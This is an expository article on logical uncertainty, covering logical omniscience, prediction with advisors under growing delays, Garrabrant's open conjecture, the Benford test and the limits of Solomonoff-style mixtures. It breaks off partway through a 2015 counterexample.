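# Predicting Logical Facts Before They Are Computed: Logical Uncertainty as a Prediction Problem with Delayed Observations

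## Uncertainty about facts that could be computed

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a statement whose truth or falsity follows from what one already knows, but which one has not worked out. The usual example is a far digit of pi. The definition of pi determines whether its 10^100th digit is a 7, but nobody has the computing power to find out, so people tend to settle on a probability of about one in ten. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, points out two odd things about this answer. Mathematicians have never proved that the ten digits occur equally often in pi, and even a proof would not make the digit random, because its value is fixed. One in ten still seems a sensible degree of belief, and anyone who was 95% sure of a 7 without a calculation to support it would seem confused.

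In a more practical case, a programmer has to choose between quicksort and mergesort, two standard sorting procedures, for a large dataset. They know that quicksort is usually faster, but not whether it will be faster on this dataset. They could run both and compare, but that would defeat the purpose because they would have sorted the data twice. The example is from *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems*, a 2016 announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies the mathematics of reliable artificial reasoners. The programmer knows a fair amount that is relevant but lacks a theory of which parts of that knowledge to use, and how. Number theorists are in a similar position when they guess, before trying any divisors, that a large number N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, or roughly one in 230 for N near 10^100.

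A logically uncertain reasoner can know a programming language and a program without knowing what the program outputs (MIRI, *New report*, 2015). This differs from the uncertainty that probability theory usually handles. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference with a computer that has an input wire and an output wire. An observer who knows the computer's program may be unsure of the output because the input depends on a coin toss they did not see, or because the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even and they have not worked it out. Thinking harder cannot reveal how the coin landed, but it can and should change the observer's beliefs about the digit of pi, even without any new observation of the world.

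### Why the axioms leave only 0 and 1

Probability theory has no room for the second kind of ignorance. The argument takes three lines:

1. Let A be the statement that 1 + 1 = 2, and B the statement that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If B is true, it is true by calculation alone, so there is no possible case in which A holds and B fails. A implies B.
2. By the laws of probability, if A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B).
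3. P(A) = 1, so P(B) = 1.

If B is false, the same three lines applied to its negation give P(B) = 0. Either way, P(B) cannot be one in ten or any other value strictly between 0 and 1. A reasoner who obeys the axioms must assign whichever of 0 and 1 is correct, so it must already have the digit right. This built-in assumption that a reasoner knows every consequence of what it knows is called logical omniscience. It remains even in carefully built systems that assign probabilities to all sentences of arithmetic. As Yuan notes, an assignment that meets the standard conditions of coherence still gives probability 1 to everything provable.

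A betting argument leads to the same conclusion. Suppose a reasoner thinks the digit has a one-in-ten chance of being a 7, and is therefore willing to buy or sell, for ten cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if it is. A bookmaker who has computed the digit can always profit. If the digit is not a 7, the bookmaker sells the ticket, and the reasoner loses ten cents in every possible state of the world. If it is a 7, the bookmaker buys the ticket, and the reasoner loses ninety cents. The reasoner's only fault is not having done a computation that the bookmaker had done, yet philosophers usually take a guaranteed loss like this as the mark of irrational belief.

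Omniscience enters into ordinary reasoning about evidence, so it is not a harmless idealisation, though some philosophers defend it as a standard for ideal reasoners that real ones fall short of. Weighing a hypothesis against an observation requires the probability of the observation given the hypothesis, and, as LessWrong's *Logical Uncertainty* points out, this requires knowing what the hypothesis implies. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes the sort of agent the standard theory fits as a player who can hold an entire video game in his head. He may not know which game he is playing, but for any given game he knows exactly what each sequence of button presses will do. The programmer choosing a sorting method lacks this kind of knowledge and could follow the advice to be omniscient only by running both programs.

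### Loosening the rule

The difficulty goes back at least to 1950, when *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (Good, 1950) gave degrees of belief about mathematical theorems their own section, less than a page long. Good was willing to treat a body of beliefs as reasonable until reasoning exposed a contradiction in it. *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (Hacking, 2012), a reprint of a 1967 paper, took up the statistician Leonard Savage's complaint that a person who had to bet on a remote digit of pi would have to compute it to comply with the theory of personal probability, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and their co-authors cite Hacking among those who would suspend the rule P(A) ≤ P(B) until the reasoner has proved that A implies B.

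In 1983 the philosopher Daniel Garber argued in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* that logical omniscience also causes a problem for the Bayesian theory of scientific evidence. His main example was Einstein, who in 1915 supported his new theory of gravity by showing that it explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers had known of the anomaly for more than half a century, so its probability was already 1. By Bayes' theorem, a fact with probability 1 cannot raise the probability of anything, yet the anomaly plainly raised Einstein's confidence in his theory. Garber's explanation, which seems right, is that Einstein learned that his theory entailed the anomaly. A logically omniscient Einstein would have known this as soon as he wrote the theory down, so he could not have learned it later.

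Garber's remedy was to use a smaller language. For a given problem, the reasoner lists the hypotheses and the possible evidence, and adds sentences of the form "A entails B", each treated as an unanalyzed unit. The possible states of the world are the ways of marking these sentences true or false. In some states "A entails B" is false, so a bet against it no longer loses in every state, and the sentence can have any probability from 0 to 1. Garber also required that anyone certain of both A and "A entails B" be certain of B. He proved that, even with this constraint, a reasoner can give every entailment a probability strictly between 0 and 1, except when A is a tautology and B is a contradiction.

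David Corfield, a philosopher of mathematics, worked through a small example of such learning in a comment on Yuan's article. Someone has derived a formula for the curved surface area of a cone with its tip cut off, and is 50% confident in it. They already know the area of a flat ring, and a friend tells them that the formula gives this area when the height is zero. Suppose they had assigned a 10% probability to the formula being wrong but still passing this test. Their probability that it would pass was then 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, so learning that it passes raises their confidence to 0.5/0.6, or about 83%.

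The arithmetic is correct, but nothing in Garber's framework favours 10% over, say, 40%. With 40%, the same news would have moved the same person only to 56%. Garber removed a prohibition but left the reasoner free to believe almost anything. Suspending the rule until a proof is found leaves the same gap. A reasoner who has not yet proved anything about the 10^100th digit of pi can put 10% or 99% on its being a 7 without breaking any rule. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and their co-authors object that this whole family of proposals leaves open what the probabilities should be before the proof arrives, which is the only time anyone needs them if the computation is too long to run.

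### Two things to ask of a good reasoner

No accepted theory determines which probabilities are reasonable, so researchers have mostly listed properties that a good reasoner should have and then checked whether any algorithm can have them. In the 2016 announcement, MIRI asked for two such properties.

One requirement is that a reasoner respect logical relations between claims before it can prove them. For example, "this program outputs an odd number" and "this program outputs an even number" cannot both be true, so a good reasoner should come to give them probabilities that sum to at most 1 well before it can run the program. If the probabilities only had to meet this limit once the output was known, a reasoner could put 100% on both claims until then.

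The other is attention to frequencies. A reasoner that has seen many digits of pi, and has noticed that about a tenth of them are 7s, should give a probability of about 10% to the 10^100th digit being a 7 if it knows nothing more specific. It relies on how often similar claims have turned out true, without having proved that the digits are evenly spread. Much of the difficulty is in deciding which claims are similar, because every claim belongs to many classes. The quicksort claim is about quicksort, about datasets of a certain size, and perhaps about data that is already nearly in order, and quicksort's record may be quite different in each class.

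A reasoner can meet one of the two demands without meeting the other. It could give 90% to "the digit is a 7" and 10% to "the digit is not a 7", which is consistent but badly wrong about frequencies. Or it could judge "odd" by one class of past programs and "even" by another, and get 60% and 70%, which follow the frequencies but are inconsistent because they add up to more than 100%. MIRI reported a method for each demand but no way to combine them. Later the same year, *Logical Induction* proposed a single criterion that covers both.

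Frequencies are the part of the problem that can be turned into a prediction game. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) does this, starting from a branch of computer science in which the learner has advisors.

### Prediction with advisors

Each round of the game poses one yes-or-no question, such as whether the next decimal of pi is a 7. Advisors, which are prediction rules, each output a probability for "yes". The learner, the algorithm under test, receives these and outputs its own probability. Then the answer arrives, and every participant incurs a loss that depends on how much probability it gave to the correct answer. In the ordinary version, all this happens before the next question. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor call the advisors forecasters. Other writers call them experts, which can mislead because an advisor need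 not be accurate.

Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what turned out to be true. With natural logarithms, an advisor that gave a 10% probability to the digit being a 7 has a loss of 2.30 if it is a 7, and 0.11 if it is not, because it gave 90% to the digit not being a 7. An advisor that gave probability zero to something true has an infinite loss. Squared loss is (1 − p)² if the answer is yes and p² if it is no, where p is the probability given to "yes", so it never exceeds 1.

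Both losses are suitable for measuring beliefs because an advisor that gives the same probability p in every round minimizes its average loss by setting p to the true frequency of "yes" answers. Suppose that frequency is q over a long run of rounds. The average squared loss is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², and its derivative with respect to p is 2(p − q), which is zero only when p = q. The average log loss, −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), is also smallest at p = q.

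The first hundred decimals of pi contain eight 7s. Three advisors that give the same probability to a 7 every time would have these totals:

| Probability given to a 7 | Total log loss | Total squared loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 37.77 | 7.85 |
| 0.10 | 28.11 | 7.40 |
| 0.50 | 69.31 | 25.00 |

The advisor at 0.10 does best under both log loss and squared loss. Its lead over the advisor at 0.01 is large under log loss and small under squared loss, because log loss heavily penalizes near-certain predictions that turn out wrong.

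This explains how a probability can be right for a digit that is not random. One in ten is a poor description of any single digit, which either is a 7 or is not, but as a policy over many digits it has a lower total loss than the competing policies. That result depends on which advisors are competing, since an advisor that computed every digit would have a total loss of zero. The game is informative about logical uncertainty only when the advisors have to answer with less computation than it would take to settle the question.

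Regret is the usual measure of the learner's success. It is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best advisor in hindsight. A learner that gave 0.2 every time would have a log loss of 33.40 on these hundred digits, and so a regret of 5.29 against the advisor at 0.10. Regret compares the learner only with the three advisors, and not with other rules such as a constant 0.08, which would have done slightly better than any of them with a loss of 27.88. In the ordinary game, the standard aim is for average regret per round to shrink towards zero, so that in the long run the learner does about as well as if it had followed the best advisor from the start.

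The classic way to achieve this is a mixture. The learner gives each advisor a weight and predicts the weighted average of their predictions. When an answer comes in, the learner multiplies each advisor's weight by the probability that advisor gave the answer, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. This is Bayes' theorem with the advisors as hypotheses. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor cite the computer scientists Littlestone and Warmuth as an early source for this general style of learning from advisors, and a large literature has followed.

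With just the advisors at 0.10 and 0.50, weighted equally at the start, the learner's first prediction is 0.30. The first decimal of pi is 1. The advisors had given probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 to it not being a 7, so their weights become 0.64 and 0.36, and the next prediction drops to 0.24. None of the first ten decimals is a 7, so after them the advisor at 0.10 is ahead by about 357 to 1 and the learner predicts 0.101. The thirteenth decimal is a 7, which favours the other advisor and cuts the lead to a fifth, from roughly 1,157 to 1 down to 231 to 1. Still, after a hundred decimals the lead is around 8 × 10^17 to 1, and the learner's total log loss is 28.81, for a regret of 0.69.

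The learner reached that result by updating its weights a hundred times, once after each digit and before predicting the next. If the digits were too far out to compute yet, it would have to make many predictions with the old weights before it saw any answer it could use to update them, and mixtures can predict very badly in that situation.

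## How logical facts become a sequence with late answers

A reasoner with limited time can compute the early digits of pi but has to guess later ones, and as it gets more time it can check some of its old guesses. The prediction game can therefore model logical uncertainty if its questions are computations and each answer arrives only when the reasoner has had enough time to run the computation.

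### Harder questions as time goes on

A single statement is a poor test of such a reasoner, because a program that searches through all possible proofs will eventually give the correct value, 1 or 0, to any provable or disprovable statement, however bad its earlier guesses were. In *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty Introduction*, the first post in a series, Garrabrant instead asks harder questions as the program gets more time. At stage n of his example, the program estimates the probability that the n↑↑↑↑n-th digit of pi is a 5. The arrows stand for an operation that grows so fast that nobody could write out 3↑↑↑↑3 in full. The program can't compute any of these digits after the first couple, so it has to keep guessing, and one can ask whether its probabilities approach 1/10.

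Earlier proposals followed the probability of a single sentence as computing power grew without limit. In *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) object that this does little to constrain what a reasoner believes at any finite time. A quick answer should follow the frequency among similar questions, even though the probability for each question will eventually go to 0 or 1. They therefore study the probabilities given to a sequence of sentences, each judged while it is still too hard to settle.

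### From a time limit to missing answers

The translation into a prediction game has four steps:

1. List yes-or-no computations in order of cost, and write E(n) for the true answer to the nth, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The sequence E is the environment.
2. Give the learner a time budget for item n that is far smaller than the cost of computing E(n).
3. Let the learner use the budget to run computations from the start of the list. It finishes the first k of them, where k is much smaller than n.
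4. Have the learner predict E(n) from those k answers, and then go on to item n + 1.

Garrabrant (2015), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, wrote this out as a program with two counters, one for the question it is answering and one for the answers it has obtained. The question counter goes up by one on each pass through the main loop. The answer counter goes up only when the budget allows another step of the slow computation and that step completes an answer, so it falls further behind over time. His rule for turning the answers into guesses failed, but the two counters do not depend on that rule.

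How far behind the learner falls depends on how long the items take to compute. Suppose item n takes e^n steps, and the learner has n steps available when it reaches item n. The first k items together take about 1.6 × e^k steps, so the learner can finish roughly the first ln(n) items. At the millionth item, that is only 13 computations. If item n instead took 2^n steps and the learner had n² steps available, it could finish 38, which is still a tiny fraction of the questions it has already faced.

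Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor describe the same arrangement as a training plan. A trainer who can run medium-sized computations shows a learner many small ones and trains it to predict the results of medium ones, running those to check its predictions. The trainer then shows it many medium ones and asks it to predict the results of large ones, which nobody can run. In their example, the computations are runs of a physics simulator, and the learner predicts where a ball will end up in a large environment after seeing many runs in small ones. The learner first predicts the result of each computation, then trains on that result once there is enough computing power to produce it.

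The wait between these two uses keeps growing. Most earlier research on delayed answers assumed a fixed upper limit on the delay. If every answer arrived 100 rounds late, a learner at item 1,000,000 would be missing only the last hundred or so answers, and the missing share would shrink towards zero as the sequence continued. Here the delays grow so fast that the share of answers the learner knows shrinks towards zero.

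Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor also give an example of what a learner should be able to do with so few answers. One half of the example is a sequence whose nth entry is 1 if the 10^n-th digit of pi is a 7, and 0 otherwise. A learner that could compute a trillion digits of pi would have 12 answers, and computing a thousand times as many digits would give it only three more. It should still do well by assigning a probability of about 10% that each entry it cannot compute is 1.

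The other half records which Turing machines (idealised computer programs) eventually halt. No algorithm can determine this for every machine, and if a machine runs forever, the answer may never arrive. *Benford Test with Gaps* addresses this complication for sentences that can be neither proved nor disproved. Interleaving the two halves gives a sequence in which every other entry is a fact about pi. No learner can predict the whole sequence well. A good learner would treat the pi entries as a separate group, assign them about 10% when it cannot compute the digit and nearly 0 or 1 when it can, and keep the halting entries from making those predictions worse.

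One advisor might predict well on the pi entries and badly on the halting entries, while another might do the reverse. A learner for mathematics in general would need a very long list of advisors, perhaps every program that runs fast enough. Garrabrant therefore asked whether late answers make it impossible to keep up with even two advisors that each give the same probability every time.

### The conjecture

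In Garrabrant's open problem, the environment E is any function from the natural numbers to {0, 1}. The learner M is an algorithm that receives the number n, may look up E(i) for every i < log n, and outputs a probability p(n) that E(n) is 1. János Kramár's code for the problem uses the natural logarithm. Another base would change how many answers the learner sees, but their share of all earlier answers would still approach zero as n grows.

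M is bad on E if either of these holds:

lim (n→∞) ∏ᵢ₌₁ⁿ |p(i) + E(i) − 1| / |E(i) − 1/3| = 0

lim (n→∞) ∏ᵢ₌₁ⁿ |p(i) + E(i) − 1| / |E(i) − 2/3| = 0

Otherwise M is good on E, even if the products have no limit. The conjecture is that for every algorithm M there is an environment E on which M is bad.

The numerators are the probabilities that M assigned to the true answers, since |p(i) + E(i) − 1| is p(i) when E(i) is 1 and 1 − p(i) when E(i) is 0. The denominators are the probabilities that a constant advisor assigned to the true answers. The notation is easy to misread because the formula containing 1/3 compares M with the advisor that always predicts 2/3, and the formula containing 2/3 compares M with the advisor that always predicts 1/3. For example, |E(i) − 1/3| is 2/3 when E(i) is 1 and 1/3 when E(i) is 0, which are the probabilities that the first advisor gives to those answers.

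Minus the logarithm of either product is M's total log loss minus the advisor's. This difference is M's badness relative to that advisor. The product goes to zero exactly when the badness goes to infinity, so M is bad on E if its badness relative to at least one of the two advisors tends to infinity. One more answer changes the badness by these amounts:

| M's probability of a 1 | Relative to 2/3, answer 1 | Relative to 2/3, answer 0 | Relative to 1/3, answer 1 | Relative to 1/3, answer 0 |
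|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | +0.693 | −0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/2 | +0.288 | −0.405 | −0.405 | +0.288 |
| 2/3 | 0 | 0 | −0.693 | +0.693 |

At n = 1,000,000, the natural logarithm of n is about 13.8, so M has the answers E(1) to E(13). It receives E(13) at step 442,414 and E(14) at step 1,202,605, so it makes 760,191 predictions in a row from the same 13 answers. The answer to the millionth item arrives only after step e^1,000,000, a number with 434,295 digits.

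M can trivially keep up with one of the advisors by copying it, which keeps the badness at zero. The obvious way to handle both is to switch to predicting 2/3 once the advisor at 2/3 is far enough ahead. Garrabrant worried that an environment could cause M to settle on 2/3 and from then on produce 1s only a third of the time. By the table, M's badness relative to the advisor at 1/3 would then rise by an average of 0.231 per item, without end. A learner that kept checking for such a change would detect it only after an enormous number of further predictions.

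If the conjecture were true, no learner could keep up with every countable list of advisors (one that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on). Some of those lists contain the constant advisors 1/3 and 2/3, and a learner that kept up with both would be good on every environment, which the conjecture rules out. The list of all computer programs is countable, so learning from every fast program would be impossible too. Disproving the conjecture would not show that such learning is possible, since a learner that can manage two constant advisors might still fail with a longer or more varied list. *Another Concise Open Problem*, Garrabrant's follow-up, credits Kramár with disproving the conjecture, which left the longer lists to be dealt with separately.

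### Why the advisor's lead must last

The conjecture would have been easy to prove if "bad" had meant only that the badness repeatedly becomes very large. M receives no answer beyond the thirteenth while it predicts items 14 to 1,202,604. An adversary who knows M's algorithm can therefore compute all these predictions first, then make the answers all 1s or all 0s. With all 1s, an item with prediction p adds ln(2/3) − ln p to the badness relative to the advisor at 2/3. With all 0s, it adds ln(2/3) − ln(1 − p) to the badness relative to the advisor at 1/3. The two amounts sum to at least 0.575, because p(1 − p) is never more than 1/4. At least one of the two choices therefore adds an average of at least 0.288 per item to the badness relative to the corresponding advisor.

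There are 1,202,591 items in this stretch, so the adversary can push one of the badnesses up by at least 346,000. M's results on the first 13 items can offset that by no more than about 14. The next stretch runs from item 1,202,605 to about e^1,202,605, and the adversary can do the same there on a much larger scale. There are infinitely many stretches and only two advisors, so whatever learner M is, at least one advisor will be ahead of it by larger and larger margins infinitely often.

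A definition that every learner fails cannot distinguish good learners from poor ones. Some learners would also fail it despite predicting as well as possible. If a fair coin decided whether each stretch was all 1s or all 0s, the best available prediction would be 1/2. But a learner that predicted 1/2 would fall far behind one of the constant advisors after nearly every stretch. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor found similar swings in the regret of the best forecaster in their random version of the game.

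Requiring the badness to tend to infinity removes this problem. Suppose M always predicts 1/2 and the answers are a long run of 1s followed by a much longer run of 0s. M's badness relative to the advisor at 2/3 climbs during the 1s and then drops far below zero during the 0s. If the runs keep alternating and growing, M's badness does not tend to infinity relative to any advisor, so M is not bad. If the answers are all 1s, M's badness relative to the advisor at 2/3 rises by 0.288 per item forever, so M is bad. This is the right result because M could have done better by following that advisor.

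However, this definition is weak. For M to be good, its badness relative to each advisor only has to return below some fixed level infinitely often. Between those times, M can do worse than an advisor by any amount for any length of time, so a guarantee that M is good does not limit its losses at a particular moment.

The choice of definition also affected what Garrabrant could prove. *Another Concise Open Problem* applies the same test to programs that make their predictions in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of n. The problem is to find a procedure that reads more and more of E and, if E contains a program that no other program in E defeats, eventually names only such programs. Garrabrant did not know whether this was possible when a program had to build a lead that tends to infinity to defeat another. He had a procedure for a variant in which a program could defeat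 another by having arbitrarily large leads from time to time, but that procedure only had to succeed when some program in E could withstand even exponential-time rivals.

### Why an adversary stands in for mathematics

The conjecture puts no limit on how long M may compute, so the time limit affects only which answers are available to M. If E were one particular sequence, such as the facts about pi, a learner with the right answers built in would have zero loss. The problem is nontrivial only when a single learner must handle every possible E.

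A guarantee against every environment E requires no assumed probability distribution over environments, and it would hold for mathematical facts whatever pattern they turn out to have. An alternative is to choose a distribution and ask for good predictions on average, but there is no accepted distribution for mathematics. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor ask what the "correct" probabilities are for a fixed fact that a reasoner lacks the resources to compute. They set that question aside by studying random environments, where the correct probabilities are well defined.

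Some mathematical facts behave like an adversary's choices. M is an algorithm, so whether M gives item n a probability below 1/2 is itself a computational question, and the list could include such questions. *Benford Test with Gaps* uses sentences about a predictor's own outputs in this way to prove that no algorithm can meet a certain requirement.

Contradicting M is not enough to prove the conjecture, however. A reader of Garrabrant's problem suggested setting E(n) to 1 whenever p(n) is below 1/2 and to 0 otherwise. If M alternates between 0.5 and 0.49, the answers alternate between 0 and 1. M then loses 1.41 on each pair of items, and both advisors lose 1.50. M never gives the true answer a probability above 1/2, but each advisor loses more because it is wrong half the time and more confident than M. A successful adversary has to make M do badly while one of the advisors does well.

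When an adversary chooses the environment, a learner's failure may reveal little about how well it would predict mathematical facts. An environment built to defeat one learner could be very unlike the questions mathematicians ask, and that learner might still predict the digits of pi well.

### What the model leaves out

The items in the sequence have no logical content, so if items 50 and 51 are the claims that a program's output is odd and that it is even, nothing in the model connects them. The model allows a learner to give them probabilities of 60% and 70%, although an advisor that gave 45% and 55% would have a lower total log loss whichever claim was true (1.60 against 1.71 if the answer is odd, and 1.20 against 1.27 if it is even). The learner would be penalised if such pairs kept appearing and an advisor on its list exploited them. It would then be learning the connection as a regularity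 in the answers, without recognising that the two statements exclude each other.

The model also requires the learner to give each item a single probability at a set time, with no chance to revise it after more thought. A mathematician working on a conjecture may move from 50% to 80% after checking some special cases, then to 95% on seeing the outline of a proof. Much of what people want from an account of logical uncertainty is guidance on how to make such changes. In *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, Garrabrant lists the restriction to one sentence a day among the "ugly things" about his original formulation of the problem.

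## Why standard sequence prediction gives wrong probabilities

A learner that receives answers late should at least find a stable frequency in them when the questions contain no other pattern it could use in time. Garrabrant's Benford test checks this on one family of statements. The obvious method to try is a time-limited version of Solomonoff induction, the best-known general theory of sequence prediction. It gives wrong probabilities on sequences very similar to the one in the test.

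### The Benford test

In many collections of numbers, the leading digit is d with probability log10(1 + 1/d). Under this rule, called Benford's law, about 30% of the numbers begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% with a 9. The powers of 3 provably follow it. Six of the first twenty begin with a 1, including 19,683 and 177,147.

Garrabrant and colleagues apply Benford's law to powers of 3 that quickly become too large to compute. With one arrow, 3↑3 is 3^3, or 27. Each further arrow repeats the operation before it, so 3↑↑3 is 3^(3^3), or 7,625,597,484,987, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes, each the exponent of the one below. The nth statement in the test is "The first digit of 3↑ⁿ3 is a 1", where ↑ⁿ stands for n arrows. The first two statements are false, and probably nobody will ever know whether the third is true. Someone who had to answer quickly could still use the fact that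 the number is a power of 3 to give the statement a probability of log10(2), or about 0.301.

An algorithm passes the Benford test if its probabilities for these statements converge to log10(2) as n grows. It has to answer within a time limit, which can grow as fast as an expression with any fixed number of arrows. Each statement has one more arrow than the last, so computing the answers directly eventually takes longer than any such limit allows.

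The test assumes, without proof, that these numbers follow Benford's law and that no quick calculation gives better odds on some of them. Neither assumption matters much, because any other fast-growing sequence with both properties would work. A programmer could also pass the test by writing 0.301 into the algorithm, so passing is interesting only if the algorithm finds that number from the answers it has computed.

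Garrabrant distinguished two forms of the test. In the weak form, the algorithm can be designed on the assumption that only its answers to these statements will count. In the full form, the statements are scattered through a list of all mathematical sentences, and the algorithm must identify which ones belong together. His first version used the Ackermann numbers, n↑ⁿn. When n is a power of 10, so is n↑ⁿn, and its first digit is 1. The right probability was therefore 1 for those cases and 0.301 for the rest. He later switched to 3↑ⁿ3, which removed these exceptions.

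### Irreducible patterns

If 30% of the answers are 1s, then 30% is the right probability of a 1 only if no quick rule can pick out a part of the sequence where the frequency is different. For example, half the answers in the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, and so on are 1s, but a learner that assigned probability 1/2 every time would miss the simple alternating pattern.

Garrabrant and his co-authors turn this into a definition. Let S be an infinite set of sentences, each provable or disprovable, such that a program can quickly tell whether a sentence is in S. Let W be any fast program that selects sentences from S, let K(W) be its length in bits, and let r(m, W) be the share of true sentences among the first m it selects. S is an irreducible pattern with probability p if there is a constant c such that, for every W and every m from 3 up to the number of sentences W selects,

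|r(m, W) − p| < c · K(W) · √(log log m) / √m

The right-hand side is how far a selection may deviate from p. For a 10-bit selection rule and c = 1, it is 0.149 after ten thousand sentences, 0.016 after a million and 0.002 after a hundred million. The form of this bound comes from the law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about how far the running average of coin flips deviates from its expected value. The factor K(W) allows longer rules a larger deviation, because there are so many of them that some will pick out an unusual stretch by luck.

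Garrabrant proved that if independent flips of a coin with bias p decided which sentences were true, the result would be an irreducible pattern with probability 1. The bound is tight because real coin flips would violate any bound that shrank faster. The definition therefore describes pseudorandom sentences. Computation fixes their truth values, but no predictor within the time limit can tell them from coin flips. The generalized Benford test asks an algorithm to converge to p on every irreducible pattern, whatever p is.

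### An algorithm that passes

The algorithm that Garrabrant and his co-authors built works by looking for a reference class. To judge sentence N, it goes through short programs X that pick out sets of sentences containing N, and treats each set as a candidate class. It also goes through short programs Y that pick out sets containing N, and uses these to challenge the candidates. For each possible probability P it computes the score

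max( K(X), |F − P| · √Q / (K(Y) · √(log log Q)) )

where Q is the number of sentences in both sets that it has been able to settle, and F is the share of those that are true. A score is high if X is a complicated class, or if the frequency inside the overlap is further from P than chance would explain. For each P and each Y, the algorithm uses the X with the lowest score. It then finds the Y that gives P the most trouble, and outputs the P whose worst case is least bad.

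To see why this works, suppose N belongs to an irreducible pattern Z with probability p.

1. If P is very close to p, taking X = Z meets every challenge. Whatever Y is, the frequency in the overlap of Y and Z stays near p, so the score never exceeds a fixed limit, however large N becomes.
2. If P differs from p by some fixed amount, the challenge Y = Z defeats it. The overlap of Z with any simple class X still has frequency p, so the second part of the score grows almost as fast as √Q. A complicated X has a high score because of its length.
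3. For large enough N, every P that is off by that amount therefore scores worse than one close to p, and the output converges to p.

Suppose p is 0.301 and Y is a 10-bit program. A guess of P = 0.4 scores about 6 after a million settled sentences and about 58 after a hundred million.

The result also applies to sentences that aren't about digits. Garrabrant notes that if a provable sentence is written with two, four, six and more negation signs in front, the algorithm's probabilities for these versions converge to 1, although it doesn't have time to search for a separate proof of each one. The algorithm is too slow for practical use, because it may need about N⁴ times the basic time limit for the Nth sentence. It also isn't designed to make its probabilities coherent, a problem Garrabrant and colleagues addressed in September 2016 with *Logical Induction*.

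### What the standard theory promises

The standard way to predict a sequence is to use a mixture of advisors, not to search for reference classes. Solomonoff induction, which the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, is the most general version. Its advisors are, roughly, all computable prediction rules, each with a starting weight. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) shows that if an advisor has starting weight w, the mixture's total log loss exceeds the advisor's by at most −log w, on every sequence and at every point in it. For an advisor with a starting weight of one thousandth, the difference is at most 6.9, using natural logarithms. This holds because the mixture's probability for the whole sequence is a weighted sum of the advisors' probabilities, so it is at least w times the probability given by an advisor with weight w.

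As Sterkenburg explains, the mixture over all computable predictors is not computable. If it were, an adversary could run it and always choose an answer to which the mixture assigned a probability of at most 1/2. A usable method therefore has to restrict the advisors, for example to programs that run within a time limit. But then no advisor predicts the true answers, because computing them takes longer than the limit allows.

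A bound on total loss does not guarantee good probabilities on each part of the sequence. In the comments on *Using the universal prior for logical uncertainty (retracted)*, cousin_it (2018) gives a small example after withdrawing the post's main claim. One advisor predicts that all even-numbered bits are 0 and treats the odd ones as fair coin flips, and the other does the reverse. They start with equal weights, and the sequence is all 0s. The weights swing back and forth forever, so the mixture always assigns probability 3/4 to a 0 at odd positions and 2/3 at even ones. Its loss on each pair of bits is 0.69, the same as each advisor's, so the guarantee holds even though the mixture's probability that the next bit is 0 never approaches 1.

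Garrabrant gave a worse case in the same discussion. Take a sequence whose even bits are all 1 and whose odd bits no algorithm can compute, and add an advisor that nevertheless predicts the odd bits correctly. The advisor gains weight on the odd bits, then assigns 90% probability to the next even bit being 0. It loses some weight for this, regains it on the odd bits, and repeats the cycle. Garrabrant said this problem counts against Bayesian mixtures only when the true sequence has probability zero under the prior. A reasoner with limited computing time is in much the same position when it predicts mathematical facts.

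### Sampling programs that fit the known answers

Both of those examples assume that each answer arrives before the next prediction. The method that Garrabrant first tried on the Benford test has to work with late answers as well. At position N it does the following:

1. It uses the available time to compute the first n answers, where n is much smaller than N.
2. It draws a program at random, with short programs far more likely than long ones. The program may flip coins as it runs.
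3. It checks whether the program quickly reproduces all n known answers. If not, it throws the program away and draws another.
4. It runs the surviving program as far as position N and outputs the bit that the program produces there.

The method's probability of a 1 is the chance that this procedure ends in a 1. Drawing and discarding programs has the same effect as reweighting them by Bayes' theorem, because the procedure keeps a coin-flipping program in proportion to the probability it gave to the known answers.

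There was good reason to expect standard sequence prediction to work. If a program does well in general but outputs a 1 too often on the Benford statements, it can be changed to output a 1 on 30.1% of them. The change adds a fixed number of bits to the code, which makes the program less likely to be drawn. But its advantage on the Benford statements grows without limit as more of their answers come in, so the corrected program should eventually dominate.

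But a program is kept only if it gets all the known answers right together. This favours programs that do well on the Benford statements given that they got everything else right, and such programs can do better by linking their output at one position to their output at another. This becomes a problem when the program produced the earlier output at a time when it could compute much less.

### The counterexample of July 2015

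Garrabrant made the problem concrete with a rule f that assigns a 0 or 1 to every number. Computing f(n) takes 2^n steps, and no faster algorithm can predict it consistently better than a coin that lands on 1 a third of the time. The environment is

E(2k) = f(2k)

E(2k + 1) = f(2k + 1) XOR f(10^k)

where XOR gives 1 if exactly one of the two bits is 1. A predictor has about n² steps at position n.

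At even positions, the right probability of a 1 is 1/3, because n² steps are too few to compute f(n). At odd positions, the answer is 1 when exactly one of two unknown bits is 1. Each bit behaves like an independent coin that comes up 1 with probability 1/3, so the right probability is 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. Powers of ten are even, so the right probability there is also 1/3.

When k = 10, the answer at position 21 is f(21) XOR f(10^10), and the answer at position 10^10 is just f(10^10). At position 21, a program has 441 steps, but computing f(21) would take 2,097,152, so it can do no better than to output a 1 with probability 4/9. By position 10^10, it has 10^20 steps, enough to compute f(21) and look up what it output at position 21. It still can't compute f(10^10), which would take a number of steps with about three billion digits. It also can't have the true answer at position 21, because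 that answer depends on f(10^10) too.

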